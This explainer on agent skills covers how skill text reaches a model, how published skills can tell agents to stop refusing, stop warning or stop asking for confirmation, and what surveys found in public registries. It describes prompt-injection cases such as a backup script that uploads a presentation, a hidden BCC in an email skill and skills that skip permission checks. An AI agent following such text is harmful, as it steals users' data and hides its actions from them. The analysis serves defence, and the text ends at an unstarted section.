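# Agent skills that tell a model to drop its safety behaviours

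## What agent skills and safety behaviours are

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that extends what an AI agent can do. Anyone can write one, and people publish them on open websites for others to install. An agent then reads the instructions and follows them. Most instructions cover routine tasks, such as filling in a PDF form or formatting slides the way a certain company likes. Some skills also contain what might be called safety-suppressing text, in which the author tells the model to set aside its safety training, so that it stops refusing requests, stops giving warnings, or acts without asking first.

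A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that can also act, using tools such as a file system, a shell (the computer's command line) or a browser. The software around the model, which developers call a harness, passes the model's output to these tools and feeds the results back in as text. In *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk*, written for the security company HiddenLayer, Janus and Simpson (2026) point out that a conventional program's logic is in its code, while much of an agent's behaviour comes from the text the model is given. Anyone who adds to that text can therefore influence what the agent does.

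Several people contribute to the text that an agent's model reads. The company that runs the agent writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These typically cover the model's role, tools and limits. The user types a request. The tools return web pages, files and error messages that somebody else wrote. A skill adds more text, and its author may be a stranger to everyone else involved.

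### The parts of a skill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills and first described them in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Its worked example is a harmless skill for handling PDFs. Claude could already understand PDF documents but could do little to them, such as filling in a form, so the company wrote the skill to add those abilities. The skill is a folder containing a main file called SKILL.md, two further documents (reference.md and forms.md) and a short Python script that lists the fields in a form.

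SKILL.md opens with a header. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format, requires only two header fields, a name and a description. The name can have at most 64 characters and use only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens. The description can have at most 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. A sample header in the specification is for a skill named "pdf-processing", described roughly as extracting PDF text, filling forms and merging files, for use when handling PDFs. An author may also add a licence, a compatibility note, details such as a version number, and an experimental field called allowed-tools, which lists tools the agent may run without fresh approval.

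The body follows the header and is written in ordinary prose with light formatting. The specification suggests including step-by-step instructions, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases, but it doesn't restrict what an author writes. The body of the PDF skill covers general work and refers the agent to forms.md for filling in forms. The agent can run the skill's Python script without reading it. The agent has the name and description of every installed skill from the start, but Anthropic has it read a skill's body only when the skill looks relevant to the task.

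According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), no mechanism checks that a skill's body matches its description or keeps to it. An author can put an instruction never to trouble the user with questions in a PDF skill as easily as one about listing form fields, because both are just body text.

People install skills because good ones work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that human experts had selected. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, though the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points depending on the combination. In three of the combinations, agents were also told to write their own skills first, and all three did worse than with no skill. This gives people a reason to look for skills written by others, at least carefully chosen ones. The benchmark did not test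 skills downloaded at random from public sites.

### Safety training and what it produces

A model trained only to continue text will continue almost anything, including a fraudulent email. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models score its attempts, and use the scores to make answers like the best ones more likely. Safety training is the part of this work that covers harmful requests and risky actions. It adjusts the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, and it produces a tendency to behave safely rather than a fixed rule. That tendency varies with context, and a skill is part of the context, so a paragraph in a skill could weaken it.

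Safety training produces behaviours familiar to anyone who has used a chatbot for a while. For example, a model refuses to help someone get into a former partner's email account. It warns a user who asks about taking two cold remedies together that both contain the same painkiller. An agent tidying a folder asks for confirmation before it deletes four hundred photographs. It discloses that it sent a document to an outside service for conversion, or labels a letter as written by an AI. It also reports problems it comes across, such as a suspicious charge in the accounts it is sorting, to the person in charge.

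Safety behaviours such as disclosing AI involvement can matter as much as refusal. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI and found a class of work, including legal, medical and financial advice, that AI may assist with only if a human reviews the result and the user discloses the AI's part in it. In those fields, a model that leaves out the disclosure no longer meets these conditions, even if its advice is unchanged.

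An agent's caution can also come from its skills. Ordinary skills can contain safety rules, which *No Attack Required* (2026) calls guardrails, such as a requirement for explicit confirmation before deletion. *SkillShield* (2026) describes skills whose whole purpose is protective. Each begins with a fixed preamble that tells the agent to refuse a harmful request entirely and not to rewrite it into a "safe" version. Skill text can evidently be written to make an agent either more or less cautious, and an agent that pauses before deleting something may be doing so because of its training, because of a skill, or because the harness has stopped it.

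### Suppressed behaviour, harmful orders and changed settings

When an agent uploads a user's presentation to a stranger's server without asking, it is easy to mistake the cause. The skill's author may have told the model to stop asking for permission. The author may have told it only to upload the file, and the model saw no need to ask. Or someone may have switched off the software's approval step, which the model doesn't control.

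Only an instruction to stop asking is safety-suppressing text. It applies to the model's general behaviour, so if it works, it can affect requests its author never thought of. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) includes a defensive system prompt that lists warning signs, and several fit this description closely: instructions not to mention something to the user, not to confirm with the user, or to act before responding. The prompt also tells the agent to treat skill text as hostile if it poses as the operator or an oversight body.

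A skill can get an agent to carry out a single harmful action without telling it to drop its safety behaviours. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) took a skill that Anthropic publishes for editing PowerPoint files and added a line telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script actually sent the presentation to an outside address. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran it and then told the user that it had made a backup. The added line didn't mention refusing, warning or confirming. It worked because making a backup sounds sensible.

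In the same experiment, the researchers chose the option to allow Python commands and not ask again whenever Claude Code asked to run one. That approval usually covered the later upload, so no question appeared. This removed a check in the harness without changing the model's training. The allowed-tools field in a skill's header can have the same effect. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. The same file can therefore remove a check in one product and leave it in place in another, however the model interprets the file's body.

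Real skills mix these elements. For example, an instruction to upload a file and not mention it both orders a harmful act and suppresses a safety behaviour. The distinction is still useful because a software maker can fix a permission setting in code, whereas safety-suppressing text has an effect only if the model follows it.

### The user as victim and the user as attacker

"Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are older terms for text that makes a model misbehave. The two may use identical wording, and they differ mainly in who supplies the text and who is harmed. A jailbreak is input meant to make a model do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The user normally supplies it and wants the forbidden result, and any harm usually falls on other people. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and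 those instructions change what the model does. The user doesn't know about them and is usually the one harmed.

The publisher of a skill that suppresses safety behaviours can be an attacker. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary who distributes skills to unsuspecting users, and they count a skill as malicious when its behaviour points to deliberate abuse. They list stealing passwords, injecting instructions to bypass safety controls, and abusing permissions as separate behaviours. Suppressing safety behaviours helps a thief because an agent that no longer asks for confirmation or discloses its actions will not alert its owner. Such skills were easy to publish on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported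 that ClawHub accepted uploads from anyone whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub was at least a week old.

Jiang and colleagues instead treat the user as the attacker, who deliberately picks a skill from a registry and has the agent do things that usage policies forbid. The victims are outsiders, such as people whose personal data the agent scrapes or the targets of a fraud. Someone who installs a skill so that a model will answer requests it would otherwise decline fits this description, and is using the skill as a ready-made jailbreak.

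Jiang and colleagues call a skill harmful when its intended use breaks usage policies. A skill for running scams can meet that definition without mentioning safety training, while one that only tells the model to stop refusing may not name any crime. Their counts of harmful skills therefore don't show how many skills tell a model to drop its safety behaviours.

The text alone often doesn't show whether the user wants the safety behaviours dropped or is the target. Someone who installs a skill advertised as giving them a model without restrictions presumably wants one, but if the same paragraph is buried in a PDF skill, the user is the target. A publisher can also combine the two by offering an unlocking skill to willing users and adding an instruction of their own. Those users wanted fewer refusals, but they may also have given up the confirmations and disclosures that would have shown them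 what the publisher was doing.

### Origin and growth

Anthropic announced agent skills on 16 October 2025, for Claude Code and its other Claude products, and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. The October announcement recommended installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others before use. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic handed the standard to an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the standard by then, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Authors had published a million skills, and users had installed skills nearly 280 million times. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still an item on the proposed roadmap.

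Each independent count covers a single registry. *Agent Skills* (2026), cited in the skills.sh row below, is a statistical study of that marketplace. The longest series for ClawHub comes from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which compared snapshots of the registry over four months.

| Date (2026) | Registry | Skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | skillsmp.com | 73,193 | Liu and colleagues |
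| January | skills.rest | 25,187 | Liu and colleagues |
| 5 February | skills.sh | 40,285 | *Agent Skills* |
| 18 March | skills.rest | 71,811 | Jiang and colleagues |
| 18 March | ClawHub | 26,629 | Jiang and colleagues |
| 20 March | ClawHub | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| 22 June | ClawHub | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| 14 July | ClawHub | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |

These figures can't be added together to give a total, and they are only approximate. The two March counts for ClawHub are two days apart and differ by almost 7,000, because Jiang and colleagues collected the skills in the registry's GitHub archive, while Xiong and Zhang later reconstructed their figure from archived records and creation dates. Many registries also index the same public files. Li and colleagues counted each source separately and got 2,014,000 skills, about twice the number Anthropic gave months later.

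Of the listings visible on ClawHub in June, 63% dated from March and April, and the number of new listings had dropped sharply by May. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment, so a person who installs a skill from the registry will usually see no sign that anyone else has looked at it.

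## How text in a skill reaches the model

Suppose a PDF skill has forty lines about reading and filling in forms, and one line telling the agent not to check with the user before changing a file. The author publishes the skill, someone installs it, and some weeks later a model reads that line. How the line reaches the model determines who can notice it and how long it can affect the agent.

According to the Agent Skills guide for developers, every compatible product should load skills in the same steps as Anthropic's products: names and descriptions first, then a skill's body when the skill looks relevant, and supporting files when the body refers to them. Developers call this method progressive disclosure and use it to save space. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that it used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than loading every skill in full. It also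 made agents slower, but more reliable and better at finding the right skill.

### Publication and installation

At first, only the author knows what a skill's files contain. A registry's operators could read them before listing the skill, but according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the major community marketplaces don't require a security review. OpenAI's store for ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on discontinued in 2024, required a security review with both automated and human checks.

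That leaves the person who installs the skill to judge it, perhaps by its popularity. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration from January in which security researchers put a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on OpenClaw's registry. They exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

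*Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that a user who installs a skill approves far more than they have reviewed. They may have seen only a description, or perhaps also the skill's text at the time, but their approval covers every later session and anything the agent can do, and it still applies if the author changes the files. In practice, a harness may ask for permission again. When Schmotz and colleagues tested their altered PowerPoint skill, Claude Code asked for permission to use the skill and then twice more to run Python commands. But users who answer these requests are approving an action, and may never see the text that led to it.

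According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code loads skills stored in a project's own skills folder, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project also gets its skills without choosing them. Agent Skills suggests that products load a project's skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted.

### The header

At the start of a session, the harness puts each skill's name and description in the system prompt or in the description of a tool that opens skills. Agent Skills estimates that this takes 50 to 100 tokens per skill. If someone installs the PDF skill for a single tax form, its description is therefore loaded in every later session until they remove the skill. The description is meant to help the model choose a skill, but Anthropic classes it as "Instructions". In Claude Code, a skill's author can keep the description from being loaded this way by letting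 only the user invoke the skill, but an author trying to influence the model has no reason to do so.

An order in the description can therefore affect an agent that never uses the skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that reviewers usually give the body more attention than the header, even though the header is the part that always reaches the model. Claude Code cuts each listing off at 1,536 characters, but an order to stop asking questions fits easily within that limit. Schmotz and colleagues report that it made no difference whether they put their added line in the description or the body, though they give no success rates.

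### The body

The model decides whether to open a skill based on its description, so the author can strongly influence how often the body loads by how they write that description. The body will load much more often if the description claims to help with any document than if it mentions only PDF forms. The registry's operators and the person installing the skill could have read the body beforehand, but nobody has to approve the text again before the model acts on it.

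Sources disagree about how much authority the body has. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* places an active skill at "operator level", meaning its instructions carry the same authority as the system prompt. That fits the header, but the body usually enters at a lower level. In Claude Code, it enters the conversation as a single message. In agents that open it with their ordinary file-reading tool, it arrives as a tool result, as a web page would. This could matter because some developers train models to rank instructions by their source. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* acknowledges that the outcome of a conflict between a skill and a user depends on the model and the harness.

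Anthropic says that the body of a skill, once loaded, stays in the conversation across later turns, and it advises authors to write anything that should apply throughout a task as a standing instruction. So the extra line in the PDF skill can affect work that has nothing to do with PDFs. If the user finishes the form and then asks the agent to tidy a folder, the conversation still contains the instruction not to check before changing files.

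A skill's text can remain in the model's context even after a long conversation. When Claude Code runs short of space, it summarises the conversation and then adds back the first 5,000 tokens of each skill used, starting with the most recent. It stops at 25,000 tokens, which is enough for five long skills. Agent Skills likewise advises developers to exempt skill text from trimming, because an agent that loses its instructions performs worse without any visible error. This is sensible for an honest skill, but a user's request, made an hour earlier, to be asked before every deletion may survive only as part of the summary, while the skill's text returns word for word.

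Deleting a skill in the middle of a session removes it from the skill list but leaves its loaded text in the conversation. Claude Code withdraws any approval that came from the skill's allowed-tools field when the user sends the next message, but a sentence in the loaded text telling the agent not to ask for approval remains.

### Supporting files, scripts and web pages

The body of a skill can direct the agent to other files in the skill's folder. The same author wrote these files and the same people could have checked them, but they give a reviewer more to read. Schmotz and colleagues note that long files and references between files make human oversight difficult. Scripts are harder for the agent to judge than other files because, if it runs one without reading it, it sees only the output. That output is also text and can contain instructions.

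A skill can also send the agent to a web page, which may have a different author. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* therefore distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In direct injection, the hostile instructions are in the skill's main file. In indirect injection, somebody else has put them in a page, document or bug report that the skill fetches, and the skill's own text may contain nothing hostile. Indirect injection is easier to defend against, because a harness can treat everything it fetches as untrusted. With direct injection, a reviewer has to know what the skill is supposed to do to tell a hostile instruction from an intended one, and the skill's description is too vague to settle that.

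Whoever controls a page that a skill links to can change it after the skill has been reviewed. The security company AIR did this with a harmless test skill, described in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that the scanners AIR tested looked only at the files in the package, while the instructions that mattered were on the linked page. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* counts this case as indirect injection even though AIR controlled both the skill and the page, so its two kinds of injection differ in where the text is kept, not necessarily in who wrote it. It also cites an AIR survey of 142,836 published skills, which found that about one in eight refer to outside sources of instructions that AIR considered untrusted.

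### Why an order looks normal in a skill

An instruction to stop asking the owner for permission looks wrong in an email, because neither a person nor a well-trained model expects an email to set rules for an agent. It stands out less in a skill, which consists of such rules. Schmotz and colleagues made this argument on 24 October 2025, eight days after Anthropic announced skills. They wrote that a model typically reads every line of a skill as an instruction, so an attacker doesn't need the repeated refinement that an injection in an email or website may take. Defences that look for instructions in data don't help, since everything in a skill is an instruction. An attacker can also place the hostile line among others on the same subject, where a human reader is less likely to notice it.

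They supported this with the altered PowerPoint skill that led Claude Code to upload a presentation. They then loaded the same skill into Claude's web interface, where the attack failed at first because programs could contact only the servers that supply software packages. This restriction did not affect what Claude wrote, however, and the researchers changed the skill so that Claude added a link to its answer. The link's address contained a password from the last slide, so anyone who clicked it would have given the password away.

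The paper demonstrates the attack on one skill and one company's products as of October 2025, but doesn't say how often it failed. The comparison with emails and websites rests on other people's research. The attack on Claude Code also assumed a user who doesn't read every line and chooses not to be asked again. The experiment didn't test safety-suppressing text, since the added line contained none.

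The argument applies much better to some safety behaviours than to others. People who write legitimate skills often have good reason to limit the agent's questions. Anthropic documents a header field that removes tools from the agent while a skill is active, and its example is the tool for asking the user questions, which would hold up a background job. An instruction to work without interruption is therefore ordinary in a skill, and a hostile author can use much the same words. An instruction to stop refusing dangerous requests has no such ordinary use, so it would look odd in a skill for handling PDFs, to a reader and perhaps to the model, though less odd than in an email.

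*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, which first appeared in April 2026 and has since been revised, traces the problem to the skill format. The author's instructions and any material the skill brings in are all plain text in one channel, whereas a well-built database takes commands and data through separate channels, so it never runs a customer's name as a command. The paper sorts the resulting threats into seven categories: getting a malicious skill installed, abusing the user's consent, prompt injection, running malicious code, stealing data, persisting after the session, and spreading between agents. It divides these into nineteen scenarios and rates the evidence for each.

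The scheme covers only attackers who work against the user, and it excludes jailbreaks. The extra line in the PDF skill therefore counts as direct injection, but the scheme doesn't cover a skill that someone installs to get fewer refusals.

### How other channels compare

A stranger's text can also reach an agent by routes other than skills. The table covers the same questions for those routes. A project rule file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, contains standing instructions that a coding agent reads whenever it works on a project. A persona file sets an agent's character and manner.

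| Channel | Who writes it | Who could check it | When the model gets it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill header | The skill's author | The registry and the installer | At the start of every session | Until the user removes the skill |
| Skill body | The skill's author | The registry and the installer | When the model or user picks the skill | Usually the rest of the conversation |
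| Tool description | The tool's developer | Whoever connects the tool | While the tool is connected | Until the user disconnects it |
| Project rule file | Anyone who can change the project | Other people on the project | At the start of every session there | Until someone edits it |
| Memory or persona file | The user, the agent or a skill | The user, if they think to look | At the start of a session or during a task | Until someone deletes the entry |
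| Web page or email | Anyone | Usually nobody | When the agent opens it | At most the rest of the conversation |
| Another agent's post | That agent, or whoever has influenced it | Usually nobody | When the agent reads it | At most the rest of the conversation |

Rule files are the most similar to skills, because people expect both to consist of instructions. A rule file loads in full every time, whereas a skill's body loads only when the agent needs it. Rule files are less useful to an attacker because each affects only the people who work on one project, while a registry can deliver a skill to thousands of strangers. Similar attacks have worked on them, though. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites research by the company Pillar Security, which hid instructions in rule files so that the model could read them but a human reviewer couldn't. The coding assistants Copilot and Cursor then wrote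 code with a concealed weakness and didn't mention it.

Tool descriptions leave less room for instructions than skills do. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools, developers describe each tool and list its inputs. The model fills in the inputs and doesn't have to follow a written procedure, so *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says the protocol partly separates instructions from data. But the description is still prose written by a stranger, and nobody has to review it before publication.

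Web pages and emails can come from the widest range of people, and an agent has the least reason to follow instructions in them. Posts by other agents fall somewhere in between. An agent that receives work from another has reason to follow the instructions that come with it, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* warns that one compromised agent could pass instructions on to others that never installed the skill. It found no documented case involving skills and bases the warning on the design of such systems and on research into other kinds of agents.

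### Text that acts once and text that persists

An instruction on a web page normally stops affecting the agent when the conversation ends. A skill's body also leaves the context then, but it returns whenever the agent opens the skill again, until the skill is removed. An instruction can last longer if the agent writes it down. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an agent that can write files can usually also change the rule files it reads at start-up. A skill could, for example, have the agent record that the user prefers not to be asked for confirmation. In the next session, the agent has no way to tell whether that note came from the user or a skill, and deleting the skill doesn't delete the note.

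OpenClaw offered little protection against this in early 2026. MITRE found that its memory stored text from web pages, the user's commands and the output of third-party skills in the same way, with no record of how much to trust each and no expiry date. Skills could write to this memory directly.

A web page can have the same effect if it gets the agent to act. MITRE describes a demonstration by HiddenLayer in which a malicious page led OpenClaw to run a script once, and the script planted instructions in the system prompts of later sessions. From then on, the attacker could send the agent new commands from a remote server. The user would have had to find and delete what the script left behind.

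Changed settings can persist too. In another case that MITRE examined, an attacker who had taken control of OpenClaw through a malicious link could change its configuration so that it no longer asked the user for confirmation. Such a change doesn't depend on the model following any text. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* repeats advice from the security company Snyk to inspect memory and rule files after installing a skill from an untrusted source.

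## What has been found in public skill registries

Since the start of 2026, researchers and security companies have searched public registries for dangerous skills. Their estimates range from about one skill in 600 to nearly one in five, but none of the searches set out to count text that suppresses safety behaviours. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*) reports the closest figure, 24 confirmed malicious skills that override the model's instructions, out of 98,380. The number of skills that tell a model to drop its safety behaviours is probably higher, because the researchers could confirm such a skill only if it also did something detectable, such as sending out a password.

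### How 98,380 skills became 157

Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills stored in public GitHub projects. They began with an automated scan for 14 suspicious patterns. In scripts, the scan looked for code that, for example, reads passwords or downloads and runs a program. Fixed search patterns work badly on prose, so the researchers also had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, read each SKILL.md for instructions that override others, are hidden, or push the agent towards unsafe actions. The scan flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

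The researchers then ran each of these skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they had planted fake passwords and keys. They kept for review the 762 skills that, within 60 seconds, sent the fake credentials to an outside address, made an unexpected network connection, unpacked disguised code, or tried to gain administrator rights.

Two researchers separately examined the code and behaviour of all 762 skills, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools with alarming functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

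One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, naming each after a different well-known brand. Percentages of the 157 therefore largely reflect that publisher's skills.

### Overrides and silenced warnings

Liu and colleagues labelled all 632 instances of attack techniques they found in the confirmed skills, 84% of which were in SKILL.md files. Two of the labels concern safety behaviours. "Instruction override" (39 instances) covers text that bypasses safety controls and constraints. "Behaviour manipulation" (119 instances) covers text that changes how the agent makes decisions, which skill authors used, among other things, to stop the agent from warning the user.

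These are counts of instances, so the number of skills is lower. The 39 overrides are in 24 skills, one of which has five overrides. The 119 instances of behaviour manipulation are in at most 109 skills.

The labels also don't quite match safety-suppressing text. The researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to treat any attempt to supersede what the user or the system had said as an override, and some of those attempts may have nothing to do with safety. A finer breakdown in the same paper lists 60 instruction overrides, 35 safety bypasses and 20 instructions to keep something secret, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 39. The figures are enough to show that such text exists in public registries, but small differences between them mean little.

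One of the confirmed skills handles email. It tells the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient without asking the user's permission or mentioning the copy, which combines a harmful order with the suppression of two safety behaviours, confirmation and disclosure. Another skill, presented as an integration with the messaging service Slack, forbids the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions. Legitimate skills for background jobs can include the same ban, so the ban alone wouldn't identify the skill as malicious.

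In both examples, the author wants the agent to act without the user noticing. Neither skill tries to make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

Liu and colleagues rated about three quarters of the overrides as critical, but only 5% of the behaviour manipulation cases. A registry that reviewed the most severe findings first would therefore reach the silenced warnings late, even though they can keep a victim from noticing the theft.

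Three other skills used an option in Claude Code that skips its permission checks. One of these also sent all of the user's requests to Claude through a server the attacker controlled. Both methods change settings rather than telling the model to drop its safety behaviours.

### Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers

Skills that download and run a remote script seldom contain an override. Liu and colleagues found 110 skills with a remote script but no override, which they called Data Thieves, and 16 with an override but no remote script, which they called Agent Hijackers. Eight skills had both, fewer than the roughly 18 expected if the two techniques were unrelated. The Data Thieves were far more likely than the Agent Hijackers to collect credentials and send data out.

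The split makes sense because an attacker whose program does the stealing only needs the agent to start it. An attacker who wants the agent itself to carry out the attack has to change how the agent behaves, and may not need a program at all.

But the publisher with 85 skills accounts for much of the pattern. At least 83 of those skills run a remote script. If none of them contains an override, one would expect 11 or 12 of the other 72 confirmed skills to combine the techniques, and eight do, which is much weaker evidence of two separate kinds of attacker. It's also safer to read the two names as descriptions of technique. Liu and colleagues describe the hijackers' aim as control and not data theft, yet one of their examples is the email skill, which steals the user's correspondence.

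The distinction still matters to anyone looking for these skills, because a program that watches for suspicious code can miss an Agent Hijacker altogether.

### What the confirmed count leaves out

GPT-5.2 would probably flag, in the initial scan, a skill with no scripts whose body only tells the model to stop refusing requests and to leave out warnings. In the sandbox, however, the skill would not send passwords, open unexpected connections, unpack code or seek administrator rights, so the researchers would have set it aside without a manual review.

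Liu and colleagues count such text as malicious, but none of the four signs they looked for in the sandbox would reveal it. The 24 skills with overrides all showed some other sign of an attack, so they can't be used to estimate how common overrides are among skills that steal nothing. Skills that drop other safety behaviours can be missed in the same way. A skill that tells the agent to delete files without asking could ruin someone's work, but deleting files isn't one of the four signs.

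The study does not cover some of these skills, because it excludes attacks on the underlying model and users who install a skill to get fewer refusals.

The undercount could be large. If the initial scan caught all the relevant wording, between 24 and 4,287 skills contain overrides, or 0.02% to 4.4% of the collection. Knowing how many of the 4,287 the scan flagged for their wording alone could narrow this range, but Liu and colleagues published the confirmed skills and their software without the full list of candidates. Anyone who runs the software now will get a different list, since a later collection in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills.

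The researchers checked 413 skills, a tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed. They judged that 93.2% contained malicious code that runs only under a condition the sandbox didn't meet, such as a certain date or a real company's computer. Another 1.9% were attacks that the sandbox had missed, and 4.9% were legitimate security tools. If the same 93.2% held for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the headline figure of 157 would be a small fraction of the total.

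I would be slow to accept that.

The researchers never saw this code in action, and most of the skills they had rejected by hand turned out to be legitimate tools. The check also doesn't cover safety-suppressing text, since none of its three categories fits a skill whose only fault is its instructions to the model.

### What the other surveys counted

Two surveys of ClawHub each found that about 1.9% of the skills they examined were malicious or likely to be. *ClawdPwned* assessed 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language models and judged 49 likely to be malicious. One of these skills collects the user's full credit card details and makes purchases on its own. Another plants the attacker's text in the agent's memory. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues examined 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk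 and confirmed 76 as malicious.

The Snyk researchers sorted problems by severity and found that 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical problem, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. Less severe categories cover risky habits, such as asking users to paste in passwords. On ClawHub, 2.6% of skills were flagged for prompt injection, compared with none of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. All of the confirmed malicious skills contained malicious code, and 91% were also flagged for prompt injection. This survey, too, therefore confirmed no skill that was dangerous for its text alone.

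Jiang and colleagues found 4,858 harmful skills among 98,440, or 4.9%. The attackers in these cases are the skills' users. Cyber attacks, privacy violations and fraud were the largest prohibited categories. About 29% of the labels were for work such as financial or medical advice, where a skill counts as harmful if it provides for neither human review nor disclosure that AI was involved. A skill can lack these safeguards without telling the model to drop its safety behaviours.

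Their method would also miss most safety-suppressing text, because a model scored each skill only on its name, description and section headings. An instruction in the body of a PDF skill to stop asking for confirmation could not have affected its score. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about a quarter of the skills above their threshold weren't harmful.

Larger surveys followed. In *MalSkills* (2026), a scan of roughly 150,000 skills from seven registries flagged 620. Manual review confirmed 400 of them, including 262 previously unreported ones in three registries that say they run security checks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found multi-stage attack chains in 2,490 skills in one registry, or 5.0%. It attributed 81.1% of the problems it classified to developers' oversights and 18.9% to hostile intent. Agent hijacking was one of the larger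 categories of hostile problems, behind data theft.

The antivirus company ESET has published the largest count. It analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classed around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*.

VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, reported the highest rate of malicious skills. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that 6,637 of 35,878 skills submitted to the service were malicious. In 62% of these, or about 4,100 skills, the attack consists entirely of ordinary sentences, with no malicious code. Liu and colleagues' sandbox could easily miss skills of this kind. Only 90 of the malicious skills hide the instruction from someone viewing the file, so a careful reader could have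 found it in most cases.

| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed in a sandbox and by hand | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 400 | About 0.3% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Malicious | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 | 1.9% |
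| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 98,440 | Harmful, scored by a model | 4,858 | 4.9% |
| Unit 42 | About 50,000 | Attack chains with several stages | 2,490 | 5.0% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical problem | 534 | 13.4% |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 | Malicious, among submitted files | 6,637 | 18.5% |

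### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in the standard of proof. Liu and colleagues ran a Cisco scanner and their own scan on the same collection of skills. Cisco's scanner rated 10.7% of the skills as critical, while their own scan flagged 4.4%. Sandbox testing reduced the 4.4% to 0.8%, and manual review reduced it further to 0.16%.

Snyk (2026) first announced its survey in February with a headline about prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give 1,467 as the number of skills, 36.8% of the total, with at least one problem below the critical level. Most of those problems are bad practice or exposure to risk, not attacks.

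*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) distinguishes risk from malice when counting skills. It cites research by Nöther and colleagues, who found that most of 473 popular skills could be made to carry out a malicious action under some configuration. This finding shows how much skills are able to do, but it is very little evidence of what their authors want. A skill that can delete files is risky in this sense even if it always asks for permission first.

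The share of harmful skills also varies by registry. Using the same method on both, Jiang and colleagues found that 8.8% of skills on ClawHub were harmful, compared with 3.5% on skills.rest. VirusTotal's 18.5% covers files that people chose to submit, often presumably because they already had doubts about them, so it isn't the rate for any registry.

Rates also change as a survey grows. Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* reports that between March and May 2026, a count matching ESET's rose from about 600 malicious skills to more than 3,000, while the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to 0.3%. Skills may have become safer on average, or the later scans may just have covered safer sources.

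Some of the skills counted as malicious may not be attacks. Liu and colleagues' confirmed set includes a PowerPoint skill with three added lines. It closely resembles the one Schmotz and colleagues had altered a few months earlier and could be a copy of that demonstration. VirusTotal notes that some of the skills with hidden text are proofs of concept with harmless or unfinished instructions. These skills still matter because an agent that installs one will read it like any other, but they are poor evidence of how many criminals are at work.

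### Skills that offer to unlock a model

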